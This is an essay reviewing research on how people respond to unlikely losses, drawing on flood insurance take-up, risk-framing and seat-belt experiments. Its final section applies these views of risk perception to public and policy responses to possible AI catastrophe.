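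Other homeowners may protect their houses instead of insuring them, for example by raising the foundations. Marcoux and Wagner estimate from the savings that a raised foundation brings that such protection explains at most 25% of the gap. Few homeowners can be counting on a large mortgage to let them abandon a flooded house and leave the lender with the loss. More than three-quarters have at least as much equity in their homes as the average flood payout, and they would lose it by walking away.

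The upper estimates for aid and for protecting the house together leave at least 60% of the gap unexplained. This remainder can't all be attributed to neglect of small probabilities, because mistaken beliefs and lack of cash are also possible causes. Collier et al. conclude that researchers have some indications of why people value such insurance so little, but that the exact mechanism is unclear.

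### The mortgage rule

The law requires owners of property in a mapped flood zone to buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. GAO considers this rule the main reason people buy it. Take-up is 43% inside the zones and 2% outside, which supports GAO's view, although the risk is also higher inside.

Yet Wagner describes the rule as unenforced and cites evidence that many homeowners have never heard of it. Both accounts could be right if many lenders ask for a policy when they make the loan but don't check whether the owner renews it. The rule also applies only to homes with mortgages, which make up about 61% of homes.

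If some people buy insurance only because a lender requires it, they may not think it is worth its price. In that case, even fewer than half of high-risk homeowners would choose to pay a premium equal to their expected payout, and Wagner's estimate is too high. The 2% take-up outside the zones, where the rule doesn't apply, may be a better measure of what people choose on their own.

However, GAO estimates that about 13 million high-risk properties are outside the zones, mainly because the maps leave out flooding from heavy rain. Only 18% of the buildings hit by the 2022 Kentucky flood were inside a high-risk zone. People who learn that their house is outside a zone may conclude that it can't flood and not buy cover. In the sales figures, this would look like a threshold of concern, but the cause would be a false belief based on an official map.

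Homeowners don't completely ignore differences in risk. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) studied demand inside the zones and in lower-risk areas where buying is voluntary. They found adverse selection, meaning that people who are more likely to claim are also more likely to buy. They attributed this to the programme not using all the available information about flood risk to set premiums. Wagner found something similar for houses without raised foundations, but no sign that homeowners acted on information the programme couldn't observe. If everyone without a mortgage requirement treated floods as impossible, buyers would have no reason to be at greater risk than non-buyers.

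### What homeowners believe about floods

Marcoux and Wagner report that 60% to 70% of homeowners put the chance of flooding lower than official estimates or storm-surge models do. About 40% of those at high risk say they are "not at all worried about flooding". Underestimating the probability by half is enough to explain why someone would turn down subsidised insurance, as in the example of the household that refused a $667 premium.

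*Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* (Mol, Botzen and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite mistake in a survey of 1,848 homeowners near the Rhine and Meuse, where dikes are built to withstand all but a 1-in-1,250 or 1-in-2,000-year flood. The homeowners estimated how often their house would flood, using a scale designed for very small probabilities, or ticked a box to say "never". Many gave a probability that was much too high. They also underestimated how high the water would reach.

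The second result is less certain than the first. Mol and colleagues asked what water level people expected in a flood, then compared the answers with the maximum level. They argue that a Dutch flood would come close to the maximum because the dikes either hold or fail catastrophically. But some homeowners may have had a smaller flood in mind. An earlier survey by Wouter Botzen, Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan asked 1,035 people in New York City's floodplains about damage directly. These residents also generally overestimated the probability of a flood, and they underestimated the damage it would do.

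The American and Dutch results may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose people have only a vague idea of the risk and guess 1 in 500 wherever they live. They would overestimate it behind a Dutch dike, where the true risk is 1 in 1,250, and underestimate it in an American flood zone, where the true risk is 1 in 100. The New Yorkers had also recently been through a major hurricane, which may have raised their estimates.

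Errors about probability and damage can also cancel out. A homeowner with a 1-in-1,250 chance of losing €60,000 has an expected loss of €48 a year. If she believes the chance is 1 in 500 and the damage would be €20,000, she will put the expected loss at €40. She is wrong about both figures but nearly right about what insurance should cost. Researchers who ask only about probability could conclude that she exaggerates the danger.

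These answers suggest that some households leave their homes unprotected for reasons other than believing floods are too unlikely to matter. People who overestimate the probability and still do nothing may expect little damage, trust the authorities to maintain the dikes, or give the probability less weight when deciding than when answering a survey. If they follow a threshold rule, their threshold must be higher than their overestimate.

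### Buying after a flood and dropping the policy later

In 2014, the economist Justin Gallagher found that take-up of flood insurance in the United States jumps after a flood and returns to its earlier level within about a decade. Take-up also rises in communities that didn't flood but share a television market with one that did. Mushonga and Mishi (2022), in *Natural hazard insurance demand*, report that Gallagher's results are consistent with people revising their beliefs sensibly but forgetting past floods, or never having known about them.

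In flooded places, some people buy insurance because of the rules on aid. WBHM's *Flood risk is widespread in the U.S* explains that properties that have received federal disaster aid must have flood insurance to qualify for it again. This rule can't explain why people also bought more insurance in communities that stayed dry, since those who only saw the flood on television received no aid.

Television could have influenced them in several ways. Pictures of ruined houses may have made them worry, as the feelings view suggests, or pushed a risk they had ignored above their threshold of concern. The news could also have taught them about their own risk, or reminded them that flood insurance exists, which would fit the search-cost view. Only a survey of beliefs before and after the flood could distinguish between these explanations.

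The later decline in take-up is harder to explain if people remember what they have learned. Suppose a homeowner estimates the risk from local history. After one flood in 49 years, she puts it at about 2% a year. A second flood in year 50 doubles her estimate to 4%. Ten dry years later, the record is two floods in 60 years, so her estimate should still be 3.3%. She has little reason to behave as she did before the second flood. If take-up has returned to its old level, many people must have forgotten the flood, stopped worrying about it or moved away.

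Mushonga and Mishi cite a study by Dumm and co-authors that found a similar pattern, in which recent losses affected demand far more than older ones. Dumm and co-authors estimated that after a catastrophe, policyholders overweight the chance of another by nearly 50%. These policyholders could be overreacting at first and then returning to a reasonable view. But we can't tell from purchases alone whether demand is closer to the right level soon after a loss or later on.

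Erwann Michel-Kerjan, Sabine Lemoyne de Forges and Howard Kunreuther found in 2012 that homeowners typically hold federal flood insurance for only a few years. Some presumably move house or pay off the mortgage that required it. The effort of finding insurance might delay a first purchase, but it doesn't explain why someone would drop a policy while staying in the same house, because that person already knows that flood insurance exists, where to buy it and what it costs.

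Inertia doesn't explain why households drop their cover either, since it should lead them to keep renewing, as it did in Royal's experiment. Homeowners have more time to forget than the participants did, and in recent years they have seen much steeper price increases.

Homeowners may also come to see the premium as wasted. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year, about 97 out of 100 people who hold a policy for three years will have no reason to claim. Those who want something back for their premium, like some participants in Slovic and colleagues' games, will be tempted to cancel after a few years without a flood, however likely they think one is.

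### Whether anyone overinsures against disasters

There is plenty of evidence from the flood market that some people are unwilling to pay as much as their expected loss, but little evidence that others would pay several times as much. Such people may be rare, or their purchases may not reveal how much they would pay. If flood insurance is priced at $1,100, a homeowner who would pay $10,000 and a neighbour who would pay $1,200 both pay $1,100. Neither can buy more than $250,000 of federal cover for a house.

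Some people might pay much more, judging by Wagner's estimates. If demand responded just as weakly to price at higher prices, about a third of high-risk homeowners would still buy at five times their expected payout. But most prices in Wagner's data were far below that level, and including people whose lenders required a policy would make demand look less sensitive to price than it is. Premiums under the new pricing method won't soon show how much people would pay, because many are still below cost.

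The best sign that people overpay for disaster cover is still the 1970s survey, in which some homeowners paid far more than their own estimates of the risk justified. But even their premiums may have been low relative to the true risk. People do overpay for low deductibles, but those cover small and fairly common losses.

The usual example of people eagerly insuring against a rare disaster is flight insurance, which differs from flood insurance in several ways. A traveller could buy it for a couple of dollars just before the flight, while a homeowner has to arrange flood insurance separately from the home policy, pay about $1,100, and renew it every year. Flight insurance pays out for a death, while flood insurance covers damage to a building. Different people may also have bought them.

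Any of these differences could explain why flight cover sold and flood cover didn't. A fair test would offer the same people short-term flight and flood cover at the same time, at the same low price and with the same loading.

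## What changes decisions about unlikely losses

Each explanation of why people ignore small risks or overpay to cover them implies a different remedy. If people ignore risks below a threshold, describing a risk so that it looks more likely should lead more of them to insure. If effort puts them off, clearer information should help. If they need to picture a disaster before they will insure against it, photographs should help. Experiments with these remedies therefore also test the explanations.

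### Describing a risk over a longer period

A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. A household that ignores risks below 2% would ignore the first figure but not the second. Kunreuther and Slovic suggested in 1977 that insurers and officials describe flood risks over longer periods, an approach that had increased demand for insurance in the laboratory.

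Under expected-utility theory, the period shouldn't matter to someone who can convert a yearly chance into a 30-year one. Overweighting predicts that people will pay less relative to the expected loss when they consider a longer period, the opposite of what the threshold view predicts. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, a person would pay about 2.6 times the expected loss to cover a 1% risk for a year. If the same person considered 30 years of losses and premiums at once, they would pay only about 1.2 times the expected loss, because the 26% chance of a loss over that period gets a weight of about 30%.

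In 1978, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to wear seat belts if they saw the risks of a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury is about 33%. Of 41 people who saw the figures for a single trip, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt. Of 38 who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

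However, the researchers also told the first group that wearing seat belts was "just not necessary" and the second that it was "quite important", so the advice may have mattered more than the figures. The participants, mostly students, reported only what they expected to do.

*Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (Schwalm and Slovic, 1982) followed this up with 285 people in eight groups. Five groups saw or heard advertisements warning that one driver in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime. A sixth watched crash survivors praise seat belts, a seventh watched a film about drunk driving that didn't mention seat belts, and the eighth received no message.

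In the five lifetime-risk groups, the share of people who reported wearing seat belts more often was 8 to 29 percentage points higher than the share who reported wearing them less often. The difference was 6 points in the group given the survivors' message and −3 points in the group given no message. But it was 14 points in the group shown the drunk-driving film, higher than in two of the five lifetime-risk groups. Each group had only about 35 people, so these differences are imprecise.

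In one question, the researchers asked people whether accidents were too unlikely to make seat belts worth the inconvenience. If the lifetime figures had lifted the perceived risk above people's thresholds, the groups should have answered differently, but their answers did not differ significantly, either immediately or later. Observed seat-belt use rose sharply during the experiment, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any of the messages.

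### Buying flood insurance with a 30-year figure

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six web experiments on whether describing a risk over a longer period affects insurance purchases. In the first five, participants chose in each of 15 rounds between paying a small premium and facing a 1% chance of a much larger loss. In the first experiment, they started with $95 and could pay 45 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45. About one participant in 100 received real money based on their choices. Some participants saw the chance of a loss in one round, and others saw the chance of at least one loss over 30 rounds.

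| Experiment | Bought with the one-round figure | Increase with the 30-round figure |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with gains and losses carried over | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 72.0% | 5.7 points |
| Flood insurance, comparing several periods | 55.6% | 17.3 points |

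These estimates are for the first round, but the effect generally lasted through all 15, even though earlier research on learning from experience had suggested that people would come to ignore the stated figure. The main exception was in the flood-prone counties, where the effect disappeared in the round after a flood. Many insured participants there seem to have dropped their policies then.

Chaudhry and colleagues also checked whether the 30-year figure worked only by misleading people about the yearly risk, by showing some residents of the flood-prone counties both figures. Across all rounds, take-up was 65.2% with the yearly figure alone, 70.4% with the 30-year figure alone and 68.2% with both, so more than half of the increase remained when people saw the yearly figure too. However, the analysis treats each person's 15 choices as if 15 different people had made them, which overstates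 the certainty of these small differences.

The fifth experiment is the best evidence for the threshold view. Compared with showing participants the yearly figure, take-up was 14.1 percentage points higher when they saw a 5% chance over five years, 16.0 points higher for 10% over ten years, 17.3 points higher for 26% over 30 years and 16.8 points higher for 87% over 200 years. Take-up would jump and then level off in roughly this way if about one participant in six had a threshold between 1% and 5% and the rest would have made the same choice whichever figure they saw.

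The final experiment complicates that account. It gave 2,303 people one decision each and varied the probability and the period separately. With a ten-year period, take-up rose from under 40% at a probability of 1% to over 55% at 10%, which a threshold could explain. But take-up kept rising at higher probabilities, so either people's thresholds vary widely or people also respond to probability above their thresholds. With a 200-year period, take-up rose about half as fast, so participants paid some attention to the period.

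They may not have paid enough. A 26% chance over ten years is about 3% a year, about 20 times the yearly risk of the same chance spread over 200 years (0.15%). Yet for probabilities below 50%, people behaved much the same whichever period they saw.

Perhaps many participants compared a risk over many years with the price of insurance for one. In the first experiment, participants saw the 26% chance of a loss over 30 rounds beside the 45-cent price of insurance for one round. Insurance for all 30 would have cost $13.50. The longer period didn't affect their pay, because the experimenters restored the $95 after every round and paid the winners for just one round. A better test would present both the risk and the premium over the longer period. If more people still bought insurance, the threshold view would have much stronger support.

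Describing a risk over a short period can also give people false reassurance. Chaudhry and colleagues noticed that insurance purchases dipped in round 6 among participants who had seen the risk stated over five years, and in round 11 among those who had seen it stated over ten, apparently because some thought the danger had passed.

### Photographs and familiar comparisons

*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found that people saw flooding as more dangerous when the risk they read about covered a longer period, such as 30 years. Photographs of flooded houses also increased perceived risk. The feelings view predicts the effect of the photographs better than the effect of the longer period. But perceived danger can include both worry and a belief about probability, so neither result shows which one changed or whether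 anyone would buy insurance.

Frightening messages have a poor record of getting people to wear seat belts. In 1974, Robertson and co-authors found that a television campaign did not affect whether people wore them. Slovic and colleagues argued that lurid descriptions of accidents fail unless they make an accident seem more likely. They cited a review by Higbee suggesting that a more severe threat may seem less likely. For example, people may believe that neglecting their teeth will cause cavities but not that it will cause blindness. If severe threats do seem less likely, a more frightening image could push a risk's perceived likelihood further below the threshold at which someone would act.

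People may also not know whether 1 in 100,000 is a high or low risk, and comparisons with familiar risks address this problem. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) concluded from the experiments with the fictitious chemical plant that people need fairly rich context to distinguish between low probabilities. In particular, they need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about risk.

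This counts against a simple version of the search-cost view, in which people would use the right probability if someone gave it to them. A homeowner who learns that the chance of a flood is 1% may still need to know whether that is higher than the chance of a fire or a burglary.

Good comparisons can make a risk look smaller as well as larger, so they could also help people who overpay, unlike messages that only make a risk look more likely. But Kunreuther and colleagues studied judgments of safety, so researchers would still have to test experimentally whether better judgments lead to better purchases.

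### Bundles, longer contracts and defaults

Insurers can make a policy more likely to pay out by covering several risks together. Suppose a household has a 1% chance of a flood, a 0.5% chance of a fire and a 5% chance of a burglary each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6.4%. Someone who ignores risks below 2% would not buy separate flood insurance but might buy a policy that covers all three. However, if they apply the 2% threshold to each risk separately, they will still treat the flood cover as worthless.

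If people overweight small probabilities, bundling should reduce the total they pay. Under the 1992 formula, someone would pay only about 1.3 times the expected loss for a single policy covering ten 1% risks, only one of which could happen, because the combined probability is 10%. Bundling could therefore persuade people who ignore small risks to buy insurance, while reducing how much others overpay.

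Slovic and co-authors found in 1977 that bundling a rare risk with a common one increased demand for insurance, while Schoemaker and Kunreuther found the opposite in 1979. The results may differ because some people ignore small risks and others overweight them, so bundling could raise or lower total demand depending on how many people do each. This is a guess, and testing it would require measuring what the same people would pay to insure each risk separately and both together.

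A five-year contract would also make a payout more likely before the next decision. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of at least one flood during the contract is about 5%. Homeowners would search and decide less often, and wouldn't have four chances to cancel after a year without a flood. The threshold view, the search-cost view and the evidence of inertia all give reasons to expect more households to stay insured, so higher take-up would not show which of them was right.

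Participants in Chaudhry and colleagues' study still decided every round, so the results show only the effect of describing a longer period. A longer contract also commits the buyer and fixes the price. A household that might move, or can barely afford this year's premium, may have good reason to refuse it. The dip in purchases after five rounds also suggests that people may decide they no longer need coverage when a five-year contract ends.

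Defaults could help distinguish people who haven't thought about a risk from people who have decided against insuring it. If a home policy includes flood cover unless the owner removes it, owners who never think about floods will stay insured, while those who have considered the risk and decided the cover isn't worth its price will probably still remove it. The inertia in Royal's experiment suggests that such a default would have a lasting effect.

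But people may also keep a default because they take it as advice or because opting out takes effort. An experiment could separate these reasons by making opting out equally easy for everyone, telling some participants that their default was set by chance, and asking afterwards whether they knew they were insured.

### Whether persuasion makes other people overpay

A message that persuades people who ignore a risk may also reach people who already pay too much to cover it. Researchers can't detect this by counting how many people buy insurance at a single price.

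Chaudhry and colleagues recorded only whether people bought insurance, but they set two prices in their third experiment. Some participants could insure for the expected loss of 350 talers, an invented currency, and others for 1,000 talers, about 2.9 times as much. With the yearly figure, about 53% bought at the lower price and 43% at the higher one, compared with about 66% and 57% with the 30-year figure. The differences between these shares give a rough distribution of willingness to pay.

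| Willingness to pay | With the yearly figure | With the 30-year figure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the expected loss | 47% | 34% |
| Between 1 and 2.9 times the expected loss | 10% | 9% |
| At least 2.9 times the expected loss | 43% | 57% |

The share of people who would refuse a fair premium fell by 13 points, while the share who would pay almost three times that premium rose by about 14. The share in between hardly changed. Some people may have moved straight from refusing a fair premium to accepting a very high one, or everyone's willingness to pay may have risen somewhat. Either way, the 30-year figure increased people's willingness to buy overpriced insurance about as much as their willingness to buy fairly priced insurance.

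These percentages are approximate because they come from separate groups. If participants paid little attention to the price, few people would seem willing to pay the lower price but not the higher one. We also can't tell from two prices how much more the keenest buyers would have paid. Still, the objection is serious, because a message that worked only on people who undervalued the insurance should have had less effect at the higher price.

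The danger is greater with very long periods. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that officials might describe a 0.1% yearly risk as an 18% chance over 200 years, but they also advise caution about overly long periods. If the possible damage in their final experiment was 35,000 talers, as in the previous one, a 26% chance over 200 years meant an expected loss of about 53 talers a year. A premium of 350 talers would be more than six times that. People could more easily recognise such a purchase as a bad one if they were also told the yearly probability and the total premium for the longer period.

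### Making everyone buy insurance

Governments and lenders can also require insurance instead of trying to persuade people to buy it. Slovic and colleagues quote 1972 testimony by George Bernstein, then the US Federal Insurance Administrator, that most people bought fire insurance only after banks and other lenders united in requiring it. Kunreuther and Slovic suggested a similar requirement for disaster insurance if better information failed to create enough demand.

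Whether compulsory insurance helps people who would otherwise ignore the risk depends on the price. The household with $300,000 should pay up to $1,214 to cover a 1% chance of losing $100,000, so a compulsory policy at the fair premium of $1,000 would make it $214 better off, even if it regarded the payment as a waste. If the premium were 30% higher, at $1,300, the policy would make the household $86 worse off. Requiring less cover, or covering only the largest losses, would reduce this cost.

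People who would pay several times the expected loss would buy insurance without a rule requiring it, but they may gain if the rule also controls the price. Someone willing to pay $5,000 for the same cover would get it for $1,000. They could still buy other overpriced policies, and they would worry just as much if they feared the flood itself more than the cost of the damage.

Requiring people to buy insurance avoids the need to find out why they refuse it. But the requirement may not change what they believe about the risk or how much weight they give it. If it doesn't, many will drop the policy as soon as nobody checks.

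## What each view predicts about AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause a large part of humanity to die or permanently lose control. Some writers have used research on flood insurance to explain why people might neglect this danger, and others have used research on frightening risks to explain why people might overreact to it. Neither argument applies directly, because an AI catastrophe differs in several ways from a loss that a household can insure.

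### What does not carry over from insurance

If a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to spend an insurance payout, so a policy that pays only after extinction is worth nothing under the expected-utility benchmark, however likely extinction is. If some people survive, nearly all of them will claim at once, and an insurer can't pay them all. Households therefore have no policy to buy, so researchers have no premiums or take-up figures to study.

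People can pay only for prevention, and its value depends on how much it lowers the risk. A woman who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying is paying at a rate of $10 million per expected death. If she believes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a programme of safety rules would cut it to 0.9%, the programme is worth about $10,000 to her at the same rate. If she thinks the rules wouldn't lower the risk, they are worth nothing to her, even if she puts the risk at 10%. Opposing regulation is therefore not evidence that someone is ignoring the danger.

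Everyone also shares the protection. If the programme costs $10 billion, a person who donates $100 lowers her own risk by 1 in 100 billion, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. But if 100 million taxpayers each pay $100, she gets the whole reduction of 1 in 1,000 for her $100. A selfish person could sensibly refuse to donate and still vote for the tax, so small donations are poor evidence that people give the risk too little weight.

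The students in McClelland and colleagues' auctions could see the probability of a loss, whereas experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He asks how anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. Without an agreed figure, researchers can't easily show that people overestimate or underestimate the risk. They can still ask whether people's support for protection fits what those people believe about the risk.

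There is no record of losses either. Some households with a 1% yearly flood risk will see a flood within 30 years, but nobody alive has seen humanity go extinct, however high the risk has been. People who judge only by experience can therefore be expected to all put the risk of extinction near zero. Homeowners can buy insurance after a flood, but nobody can start taking precautions after extinction, though smaller AI accidents could prompt people to take them earlier.

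Each explanation therefore has to predict how much concern, money or regulation people will support, given what they believe.

### Thresholds and decision weights

Under the threshold view, people are unconcerned about AI catastrophe if they believe its probability is below some level, and substantially concerned if they believe it is above that level. As with floods, the time period should also matter, because a yearly chance of 0.1% is below a threshold of 1% but adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

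Most of the Dutch homeowners whom Robinson and Botzen surveyed would pay something to insure against a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a flood. If people have similar thresholds for ignoring AI risk, a 5% chance of catastrophe this century would be above them, since that is about 1 in 1,950 a year. Thresholds therefore couldn't explain why someone who believes in a 5% chance shows no concern. People who neglect the risk would have to think catastrophe is less likely than that or have another reason, such as doubt that anything can be done.

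This inference has a gap, because the survey made homeowners think about floods and counted even an offer to pay €1. People could ignore the risk from AI until someone asks about it, and their support could still be far below what their beliefs justify.

If people overweight small probabilities, those who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely would support too much protection against it. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% acts as if it were 4%, and someone who believes it is 10% acts as if it were 17%. Above about 38%, people act as if the chance were lower than they believe, treating 50% as 45% and 90% as 77%. People who think catastrophe is likely would therefore support somewhat too little protection. Support would also rise too slowly with belief. If it is proportional to the probability people act on, it would be only 4.3 times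 as high among people who believe the chance is 10% as among those who believe it is 1%, when it should be 10 times as high.

These figures assume that a measure would remove the risk completely, which few AI policies would be certain to do. Eliminating a 1% risk lowers its decision weight by 4 percentage points, but cutting an 11% risk to 10% lowers it by only about 1 point, the same as the real reduction. Overweighting therefore predicts excessive support mainly for measures that seem to eliminate a small risk. The formula's numbers are only a rough guide here, as they are for other frightening outcomes.

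### Attention and worry

In Kunreuther and Pauly's model, people look into a risk only if they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. For a voter, it rarely does. If her vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding whether the government adopts a programme worth $10,000 to her, judging the programme correctly is worth a tenth of a cent. The model therefore predicts that the public will stay uninformed, while officials and AI developers, who can change the outcome, have much more reason to find out.

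The voter's calculation assumes she is selfish. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, so a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the matter would save 0.8 lives on average. Anyone who cares about strangers has a good reason to spend an evening reading about AI. Officials may not act on what they learn. McMillan and colleagues note that organisations may accept that a rare disaster is possible but spend their limited resources on less extreme scenarios they consider more likely.

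Experts could try to inform everyone, but people might not listen. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people who contribute to a shared harm and receive advice from an expert whose claims they can't check. If there are many contributors or the damage is mild, they ignore the expert and act on their earlier beliefs. Presumably they do so because an expert who cares about everyone's welfare has a reason to exaggerate to people who care mostly about their own. But only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, and the damage could be enormous, so the model gives little reason to expect those companies to ignore warnings.

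If worry drives people's choices, their support for protection should depend on how easily they can picture an AI catastrophe, and it should jump after a vivid incident. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people may value eliminating a dreaded risk almost as much when it is 20 or more times less likely. If so, people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% should support about as much protection as those who put it at 10%.

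al-Nowaihi and Dhami give a medical example of such a jump. American women made little use of breast cancer examinations until the highly publicised mastectomies of Betty Ford and Happy Rockefeller. The publicity didn't change any other woman's risk, but it may have informed women as well as frightened them. An AI accident would be even harder to interpret, because it could be real evidence that a catastrophe is more likely.

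| View | Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of concern | No support below some believed probability and substantial support above it; more support when people see the same risk stated per century | Support rises smoothly from the lowest beliefs, and the period makes no difference |
| Overweighting | Support at a believed 1% is about a quarter of support at 10% | Support at 1% is a tenth of support at 10%, or less |
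| Attention costs | The public knows little, and people who can change the outcome know more | Officials and developers know no more than the public, or free information changes nobody's views |
| Worry | Support is about the same at 1% and 10%, and jumps after a vivid incident | Support is ten times higher at 10%, and incidents change it only as much as they change beliefs |

These tests must measure how much people would give up for protection, because a yes-or-no question can mislead. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth more than $100 to anyone who puts the risk above 1 in 10,000. People who put it at 1% and people who put it at 10% should therefore both vote for a $100 tax that achieves this cut. Researchers could mistake their equal support for probability neglect, and the lack of support among people who put the risk below 1 in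 10,000 for a threshold of concern, when everyone is following the expected-utility benchmark. To avoid these mistakes, researchers would have to raise the tax until the 1% and 10% groups voted differently.

### From flood insurance to extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, connects flood insurance to human extinction in his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He notes that people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. In a 2006 draft of the chapter, he cites a 1962 suggestion by Kates that people treat the floods they have recently experienced as a limit on how bad a flood can be. He adds in the draft that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened.

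This argument is about what people believe, so it gives no reason to think that someone who already accepts a 5% risk will give it too little weight. Memory can also make people overestimate a risk. Yudkowsky cites research in which people overestimated rare causes of death, and their errors closely matched newspaper coverage. He also warns that people recall films such as *The Terminator* as if they were past cases. Without knowing which memories come to mind, we can't tell whether people will underestimate or overestimate the risk from AI.

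His argument about combined risks has a similar weakness. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, that chance is 52%. Humanity could go extinct in many ways, so people may put the total risk too low. But they also find detailed stories too plausible, which could make them overestimate the chance of one particular AI disaster.

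When Johnson and colleagues studied terrorism insurance, business students going to Thailand offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. Yudkowsky infers from this that people might pay more to prevent one specific kind of war than to defend against the same weapons from any source. For AI, this suggests that narrow measures against a vivid threat will be more popular than broad ones. It doesn't show whether people support too much or too little protection overall.

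His examples of scope neglect, a weak response to the size of a harm, are better evidence of neglect. In one study, a 600-fold increase in deaths from chlorinated drinking water raised what people would pay only from $3.78 to $15.23. If concern grows this slowly, people will give the deaths of billions little more attention than a much smaller disaster, even if they know the probability. But insensitivity to the size of a loss does not show that anyone treats a small probability as zero.

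People may also wait for others to act. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke entering it, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Someone could believe that AI is dangerous, care about it and still do nothing because nobody else seems alarmed.

Feelings about AI could also mislead researchers who compare people's beliefs about its risk with their support for regulation. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people judged a technology less risky after learning only about its benefits. If enthusiasm for AI lowers both perceived risk and support for regulation, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different evidence about the risk.

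Yudkowsky cautions against answering opponents by calling them biased. He advises first showing that they have the facts wrong, since almost any unwelcome idea can be made to look like a psychological error. This advice applies equally to people who dismiss AI risk and people who fear it.

### Other arguments for neglect

The American judge Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that societies do too little about extreme risks, partly because people have trouble thinking about very small probabilities. He proposed dividing what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, to find the probability implied by the spending. Spending $100 million a year to prevent a loss of $1,000 trillion implies a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. But this implied probability may be low because officials think the event is unlikely, give it too little weight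 or know of nothing more worth buying. Sunstein makes a related point about his two Labradors, whose reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities, though he doesn't think anyone should use such numbers to measure the real risk.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people neglect rare catastrophes because they can't recall an example, their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, and the law doesn't deter those who create the risk. Deterrence can fail without any psychological bias, because a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster that would destroy the courts. According to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, societies can learn from experience to manage shared resources such as fisheries. But they may not survive a catastrophe to learn from it, which is a reason for precaution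 even if everyone judges probabilities correctly.

Optimism applies less well to AI catastrophe. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* lists it among the reasons people ignore hurricane warnings. A homeowner can believe that a hurricane will hit the town but miss her house. She can't expect to be an exception if AI kills everyone, so only optimism about humanity as a whole could explain why she ignores that risk.

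Developers may be biased too, although they have the most reason to be informed. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* argues that a team without a mature science of AI safety may rely on intuition to judge whether its system is safe, and may persist with a failing project because it has already invested so much. Such a team could study the risk carefully and still underestimate it, so the attention-cost view is right about developers only if their effort leads to accurate beliefs.

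### Excessive fear and reasonable precaution

Sunstein (2007), in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, describes people as prone to both panic and utter neglect. In his 2002 article on probability neglect, he cited the reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax as examples of excessive fear, and called for institutions to restrain policies based on such fear.

According to a review in City Journal, Sunstein also rejects the "1 percent doctrine" associated with Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president. Under this doctrine, a government treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, which gives it 100 times its proper weight. A government following it might close America's borders to keep out a smuggled nuclear weapon, which might kill thousands by increasing global poverty. But people can reject the doctrine and still want strong action against a 1% risk of extinction from AI.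 A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which could justify very costly measures even if the risk is given only its proper weight.

Sunstein's 2024 essay considers what regulators should do if they can't assign probabilities at all. One option is the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. A piece in Lawfare argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach. Sunstein is more cautious. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when people can't judge the probabilities, have little to gain from the risk, and could suffer an unacceptable outcome.

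AI does not clearly meet the condition about gains, since eliminating its worst cases could mean losing great improvements in health and wealth. Sunstein describes a technology that could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. The maximin rule would ban it, even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. A society that applied the rule to every conceivable catastrophe could also run out of money for dangers that are less terrible but very likely.

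He therefore recommends weighing how much worse one worst case is than another against what people would give up to avoid it. When the chance of a catastrophe, including one from AI, is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

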